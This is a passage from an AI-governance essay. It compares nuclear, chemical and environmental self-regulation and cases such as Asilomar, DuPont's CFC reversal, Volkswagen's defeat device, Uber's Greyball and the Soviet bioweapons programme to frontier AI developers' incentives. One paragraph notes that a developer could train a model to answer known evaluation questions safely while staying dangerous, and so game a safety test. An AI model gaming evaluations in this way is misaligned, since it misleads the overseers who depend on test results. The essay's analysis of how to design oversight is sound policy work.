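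INPO can't close a plant, but it can put heavy pressure on its managers. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) retells Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant, whose owner, Philadelphia Electric, kept failing to fix the problems that INPO found. INPO eventually formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. INPO also has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, which can order a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case closed the plant.

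The safety record since then looks good, and no American plant has had another major accident. Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Nuclear plants produced nearly 91 percent of their maximum output in 2010, up from less than 50 percent in the early 1970s, although this measures reliability more than safety.

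Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this INPO achieved, because every plant belonged to it and there were no non-members to compare, as there were for Responsible Care. The NRC also changed its oversight after 1979, experienced operators took over more plants, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The absence of major accidents is also weaker evidence than it sounds. About 100 reactors running for 30 years amount to 3,000 reactor-years. If the true rate had been one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, or one a decade across the country, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

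Critics also doubted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was actively policing the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was true, either INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, worked without much help from the regulator or the industry was partly lucky.

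### What one fine does to everyone else

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measures what a single penalty achieves, using data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they discharged into rivers and lakes. The chemical and nuclear cases don't show this, because chemical companies faced almost no sanction for ignoring Responsible Care and nuclear companies faced several sanctions at once.

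Between 1988 and 1996, regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state, and other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly by showing every mill that the regulator is willing to punish. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations far less than an extra fine did.

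This is a large response given that the expected penalty was only about $2,700 per violation, with roughly one fine for every 18 violations. A 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by just 0.11 percent, which suggests that mills cared more about whether the regulator fined anyone than about how much. Bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator may also have hurt them more than the fine did. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a later study of environmental compliance, field data suggest that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, but laboratory experiments suggest the opposite.

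The main weakness is that the mills reported their own discharges. If a fine led them to hide violations, the figures would improve without any drop in pollution. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no sign that they did. However, inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its discharges for the visit. It is also hard to generalise from only 24 fines, nearly all from state agencies.

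Developers have had little chance to learn whether California will use SB 53's penalties, so a first fine might change their behaviour more than its size would suggest, at least for duties such as publishing risk assessments on time. A first fine would be much less likely to stop a breach worth billions. A mill gained a little extra production or saved some maintenance by violating its permit, and it would face the same regulator the next month, whereas Corvane would break the rule once to gain $50 billion.

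Enforcement also affects whether companies keep promises that go beyond the law. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to regulating themselves. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

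Close surveillance thus seems to help, while promises made under a direct threat tend to be weaker. But the researchers couldn't assign threats to companies at random, and a company that makes a promise without being threatened may have meant to comply anyway. Either way, Anthropic's choice to let in evaluators before the White House accord is more encouraging than a developer hiring an auditor because SI Force told it to. The finding about poor compliers is less encouraging, because it means that self-regulation is least reliable for the companies that most need restraining.

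### Would the same conditions work for AI?

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that in effective schemes, regulators or campaigners can put pressure on members, an impartial party judges whether members comply, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The table compares three industries on these and other conditions.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | American nuclear power | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
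|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Each company checks itself | INPO and the NRC | Mostly the companies, with METR inside Anthropic |
| Worst likely sanction | Expulsion, never used | Closure of the plant | Lawsuits, or pressure from the White House |
| Effect of one firm's disaster on the others | A worse reputation | Possible closure of the whole industry | Anything from stricter laws to a catastrophe for everyone |
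| Gain from cutting corners | Lower costs | Limited by regulated prices | Possibly a decisive lead |

The small number of AI developers should help peer inspection work. The heads of all the leading ones could meet in one room, where a bad grade would embarrass them at least as much as it did the head of a power company. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see the methods that OpenAI was competing to discover. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid that problem, but they lack the financial interest that nuclear plant owners have in catching a careless peer.

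INPO's experience also suggests that inspections can be useful even when their reports are secret. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, and Rees noticed that inspectors softened their language to protect the companies. It then began to send each report only to the plant's owner, which Ellis says made discussions more candid. The other chief executives still learned the grade, and the NRC could do its own inspection. AI developers could accept a similar arrangement, in which evaluators keep technical details confidential but give rivals an overall grade and a regulator a full report.

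The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, or about one per plant every 22 months. That may be often enough for a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI developer could train and replace several models between visits. INPO could also compare plants and learn from past failures, while reviewers of a superhuman AI system would have no example of even one year's safe operation to compare it with.

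Nuclear companies feared a rival's accident largely for political reasons, which weakens what looks like their strongest similarity to AI developers. Taylor and Wolak argue that the public could demand the closure of every nuclear plant because there were other ways to make electricity. They contrast this with banking, where firms took excessive risks before the 2008 crisis despite supervision by regulators. Governments were unlikely to shut down the whole banking industry because the economy depends on it. Frontier AI may be moving from the nuclear industry's position towards that of the banks as companies and armies come to rely on it, which would make developers less afraid that a rival's accident could hurt them.

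The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on how much a company could gain by breaking safety rules. An owner who sold electricity at a regulated price could recover reasonable costs, but had little to gain by running a reactor beyond its safe limits. Taylor and Wolak worried that this restraint would weaken as more plants sold power on open markets. The usual price there was $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour, but in Texas it reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A nuclear plant's running costs were about $15 per megawatt-hour, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn around $40,000 an hour above its running costs at normal prices and almost $3 million an hour at the peak. An owner who saw a possible fault during a peak hour would be tempted to keep the reactor running.

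Taylor and Wolak described this as a danger and did not claim to have seen it happen. Even $3 million an hour is small compared with Corvane's prize. A lead worth $50 billion over three months comes to about $23 million an hour, day and night, and Corvane might expect the advantage to last far longer. Price regulation worked by removing the reward for taking risks, which inspections alone can't do. For developers, the closest equivalent would be a common rule on the speed of development, so that a company couldn't get ahead by skipping a safety test.

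## Case histories of rules kept and broken for a large prize

A paper mill or chemical plant usually gained little from breaking a rule once. In a few well-documented cases the prize was much larger, such as a new branch of biology, a worldwide market or a secret military advantage. Historians, prosecutors and leaked documents have shown how people in those cases weighed the rule against the prize. The same five questions are useful for each:

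- How large was the prize?
- Could outsiders see a breach?
- How fast would a sanction come?
- How many rivals were there?
- Would the rule-breaker share the harm?

### Biologists who paused for seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Several laboratories planned to try this with DNA from viruses and animals. They usually worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so a dangerous new strain might have spread from a laboratory to the public.

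Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

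Their letter appeared on 26 July 1974. The pause lasted seven months, until an international conference at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Scientists there agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume with precautions against escape. Many scientists had protested against the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

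They gave up less than it might seem. The letter asked scientists to pause only some experiments, and to think carefully before using other animal DNA. Nobody was losing sales, because the technique had no practical application yet, as the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes. The pause also didn't stop anyone from claiming commercial rights. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, halfway through the pause, and the resulting patents later earned more than $200 million in licence fees.

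No law required the pause, and a small laboratory could have done a forbidden experiment in secret. But scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publication would have exposed the breach. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, were among those who asked for the pause, so the leaders in the field accepted the same limits as everyone else. And if an experiment had gone wrong, the scientists doing it would probably have fallen ill first.

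A frontier developer has less need to publish, because it can use a secret model to build a better one and sell that one without explaining how it was built.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains how DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, went from fighting limits to supporting them.

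DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked American politicians to wait two or three years for better science, and a spokesman warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. A weakness of the promise, shared by some of the AI developers' promises, was that DuPont would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

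Companies that bought CFCs acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Federal agencies then banned most sprays that contained CFCs, but European governments didn't, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. They were left with too many factories, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

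DuPont's chemists had already found possible substitutes, but they were too toxic or too expensive. No customer would pay more for a substitute while ordinary CFCs were legal, so DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. In a teaching case, the business school INSEAD (2026) asks why the company didn't turn to innovation and cooperation with governments in the early 1970s. A large part of the reason is probably that there was no market for substitutes.

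In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. The company also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

By then a limit could also make DuPont money. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the old gases, and few competitors had the skill to make them. If a ban cut the quantity DuPont sold by two-thirds but the price rose fivefold, its revenue would rise by 67 percent. Buyers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But there would be a market for the substitutes only if governments restricted the cheap gases everywhere. DuPont's support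 for the treaty also depended on assurances that it would give European producers no advantage.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required producers to halve their output by the end of the century. In March 1988, less than a week after scientists published stronger evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 2007, DuPont said it had done so "voluntarily and unilaterally" because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made the decision in 1986, when it saw its future in substitutes. Both explanations could be partly true. DuPont did act on new evidence, more than two years before governments agreed to a complete phase-out, but it kept its 1970s promise only once doing so had become cheap and perhaps profitable.

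The ban was also easy to check. Fewer than six major producers made CFCs, and the gases stay in the air for decades, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 such measurements showed that somebody was still making one of the banned gases, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China.

An AI developer with a safer product that customers won't yet pay extra for might support an industry-wide rule, as DuPont did. The comparison doesn't hold for a developer that wants to be first to superhuman intelligence. DuPont was giving up a business that hardly made money, but no substitute product would make up for losing the lead in AI.

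### Volkswagen's diesel software

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful pollutant, a new car may emit. Much stricter limits took full effect with the 2007 model year. Carmakers needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model, and the EPA wouldn't certify a car with a "defeat device", equipment that without a good technical reason weakens the pollution controls in normal driving.

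In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Its engineering supervisors realised that they couldn't build one that both met the emissions limits and attracted enough buyers. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, in which Volkswagen accepted the facts as true, describes how they used software to cheat the emissions test. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit.

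Some engineers objected that autumn. A supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught. In 2012 engineers began to suspect that some customers' cars were getting stuck in the test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They explained the problem to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. The engineers then improved the software so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen also installed the new software in older cars during maintenance, and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

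Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by testing three cars on real roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. Then the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device two weeks later, nine years after its engineers had started work on it.

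The scheme covered about 585,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce pollution. The total was roughly $15.3 billion, or $26,000 a car, excluding what it paid in other countries. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

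The fraud seems not to have been worth this risk to the company. If Volkswagen made $3,000 on each car, an invented but generous figure, it gained less than $1.8 billion in total. With a penalty of $15.3 billion, cheating would have been profitable on average only if the chance of punishment was below about 11 percent. The supervisors may have thought it was lower than that. They may also have cared more about their own careers than about the company, since anyone who cancelled the project would have had to admit failure at once, while any penalty would fall mostly on the company.

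The prospect of large fines didn't make the company confess. In April 2014 staff gave a supervisor a presentation on what discovery could cost, but the concealment continued for another sixteen months. It ended only after regulators threatened to withhold a certificate, which would have immediately stopped sales of the next models. This supports the earlier argument for sanctions that take effect before a company has its prize.

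Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly how its cars would be tested. An AI developer that knew which questions an evaluator would ask could train its model to answer those safely without removing the danger. Unannounced tests under ordinary conditions would make such cheating harder.

### Uber and the law it expected to change

Most large cities license taxis, and many limit their number. Uber, whose app connects passengers with private drivers, began operating in many of these cities without permission. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses Uber as its main example of a company whose business plan depends on changing the law.

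Uber would enter a city under a very favourable reading of the rules, or in plain breach of them. It then cut fares to gain customers quickly, sometimes so far that it was paying people to travel. Barry and Pollman describe the aim of this kind of growth as becoming "too big to ban". When officials objected, Uber urged those customers to lobby for it. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap its growth, Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that always showed a 25-minute wait and then directed users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days and dropped the plan.

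Uber also hid from inspectors. In Portland, Oregon, where it began operating without permits in December 2014, city officers tried to collect evidence by ordering rides. Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify their accounts, so that their ride requests failed or the app showed cars that didn't exist. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from officers in two weeks.

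Portland sued, and Uber agreed to stop on 21 December. Four months later the city gave it a permit under a trial scheme, and permanent rules followed. The city learned about Greyball only in March 2017, from the *New York Times*. The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017) reports that the city imposed no further penalty. The federal government had opened a criminal investigation into the tool, according to Fortune (2017).

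Leaked documents from 2013 to 2017 show similar conduct by Uber outside Portland. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Uber used a "kill switch" to cut its office computers off from its servers during raids in at least six countries. As governments in Thailand and India tried to shut the service down, Uber's head of global communications wrote to a colleague that the company was simply illegal. Uber's proposed lobbying budget for 2016 was $90 million. The company has since acknowledged mistakes and says it hasn't used a kill switch to thwart regulators since 2017. A spokeswoman for its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, denied that he ever authorised anything that would obstruct justice.

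Uber's reasoning resembles that of a developer that expects to escape punishment once it has won. Suppose a city threatened Uber with a $10 million fine and had a 50% chance of proving its case. If Uber saw only a 20% chance that the city would still want to collect once residents relied on the service, the expected penalty would be $1 million. Unlike a judgment-proof firm, which can't pay its fine, Uber could have paid but expected that nobody would ask it to. A frontier developer might expect the same if its government depended on its models.

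Uber's approach worked because people liked the service and officials answered to them. That limited what Uber could get away with, since voters could have turned against it and courts kept operating. Uber lost some of its battles, and in France it suspended its cheapest service in 2015. Authorities can also defeat this strategy by acting early. Barry and Pollman quote a commentator who contrasts Uber with Aereo, an internet television company that went out of business before it was big enough to resist. A developer that expected superhuman AI to free it from courts altogether would not need to be popular, but its bet would be much more speculative than Uber's.

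### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons, and then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had no programme left, proposed a treaty to ban them. Its draft included a ban on research and inspections of suspect sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. States signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

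At the end of 1971, while the Biological Weapons Convention was awaiting signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some in an organisation that looked civilian. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest biological weapons programme any nation has undertaken.

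The likely gain was military. The scientists wanted to use the new molecular genetics to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics and avoid identification, and the United States had just stopped competing. Fear of a rival may also have contributed. Bangor Daily News (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, contend that Soviet officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they wrongly believed America was doing the same.

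American agencies had encouraged that mistake by using a double agent to send false messages claiming that the United States still had a secret programme. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not cause the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence also never found a site where such a programme could have been operating. The false belief may therefore explain some of the Soviet programme's size better than it explains why the programme existed. Inspections would have helped in either case, because they could have exposed the Soviet programme and reassured Soviet officials that the United States did not have one.

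In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments suspected the truth, but the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat and nobody could inspect the plant. Proof came in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Russia admitted it in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force. The officials in charge kept their posts, and in 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

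The Soviet case is the clearest warning about an international AI agreement without inspection. A state could sign, see its rivals slow down, and take the chance to get ahead. Training a frontier model needs enormous data centres, which are easier to spot than a germ laboratory, but it would still be hard to tell from outside what the chips were doing.

### What separated the kept rules from the broken ones

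| Case | Prize | Could outsiders see a breach? | How fast would a sanction come? | Rivals | Would the rule-breaker share the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75: kept | Scientific credit, and later an industry | Yes, as soon as anyone published | Fast for a reputation, but no legal penalty | Several laboratories | Yes, probably first |
| CFCs: resisted, then supported | A billion-dollar market with thin profits | Yes, from production figures and the air | Customers reacted within a year or so; a treaty took 13 years | Fewer than six major producers | Yes, like everyone else |
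| Volkswagen: broken | A place in the American diesel market | Only by testing cars on the road | Six years after the first sales | Several large carmakers | Very little |
| Uber: broken | A valuation of more than $60 billion | The service, yes; Greyball, no | Within weeks for the service; none from Portland for Greyball | Taxi firms and Lyft | Very little |
| Soviet weapons: broken | A secret military advantage | Not without inspectors or a defector | None for at least 17 years | The United States and its allies | Partly, through accidents or epidemics |

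How much each group stood to lose by obeying seems to matter more than the size of the prize, which doesn't explain the pattern. Volkswagen cheated for a modest gain, while the biologists paused at the start of what became a huge industry. The biologists only had to wait, and DuPont could sell something else. Obeying would have left Volkswagen without a diesel car that Americans wanted, Uber without a business in some cities, and the Soviet military without a whole class of weapon.

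By this standard, a pause with a clear end should be easier for an AI developer to accept than an open-ended ban. But a developer in a close race may think waiting means losing, unless its rivals have to wait too. The biologists had that assurance because the leading laboratories stopped together.

Volkswagen, Uber and the Soviet Union all relied on secrecy, which also fits the pattern. Being exposed to the harm seems to have been a weaker restraint. Soviet leaders continued their programme after it had killed their own citizens, although the leaders themselves were in little danger. The number of rivals explains almost nothing in these cases.

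These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the cases differ in many ways besides the five in the table, including the kind of people involved and how long they had to keep the rule. Seven months of restraint by university scientists may be weak evidence of what a company would do over three years.

### The cases nobody knows about

These five cases are famous, and companies seldom attract attention by obeying a rule, so case histories like these can make cheating look too common. Official records make it look too rare because they omit breaches that nobody caught. Suppose 100 companies face a rule, 90 keep it, 10 secretly break it, and outsiders catch three of the ten. A historian who wrote about the three scandals and two admirable companies that kept the rule would describe breaches in 60 percent of cases, six times the true rate. A regulator who counted only known breaches would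 put the rate at 3 percent, less than a third of the true rate.

Luck played a large part in uncovering these violations. The West Virginia researchers tested only three cars. A defector revealed what the Soviet programme was doing. A newspaper exposed Greyball more than two years after Uber had used it in Portland. When Portland surveyed agencies elsewhere, seven of the 17 that replied had suspected that such tools were being used, but only four said they had evidence.

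Portland also tried to find out whether the cheating had continued. Its officers inspected some drivers by ordering rides through the app and others by walking up to them at the airport, where Uber's software couldn't choose the driver. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to inspectors, the two groups should have differed, but they didn't. An AI evaluator could do the same by testing a model through an ordinary customer's account as well as through the access the developer provides. But the Portland Bureau of Transportation acknowledged that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative", and the comparison is impossible for a model that no customer can use.

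The claim that everyone observed the biologists' seven-month pause can only cover laboratories whose work was public. The biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop making bacteria resistant to antibiotics in new ways, at a time when the Soviet Union was building a secret programme whose aims included making such bacteria. It isn't known whether any Soviet laboratory did a forbidden experiment during the pause.

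People didn't expect any of the five prizes to end the competition for good. Volkswagen wanted more sales in one country, and DuPont wanted a better market for its chemicals. The Soviet Union's biological weapons couldn't reach the United States beyond Alaska, so they would not have won the Cold War. Uber came closest to believing that success would exempt it from the rules, but it still had to plan for Lyft, angry taxi drivers and the next election.
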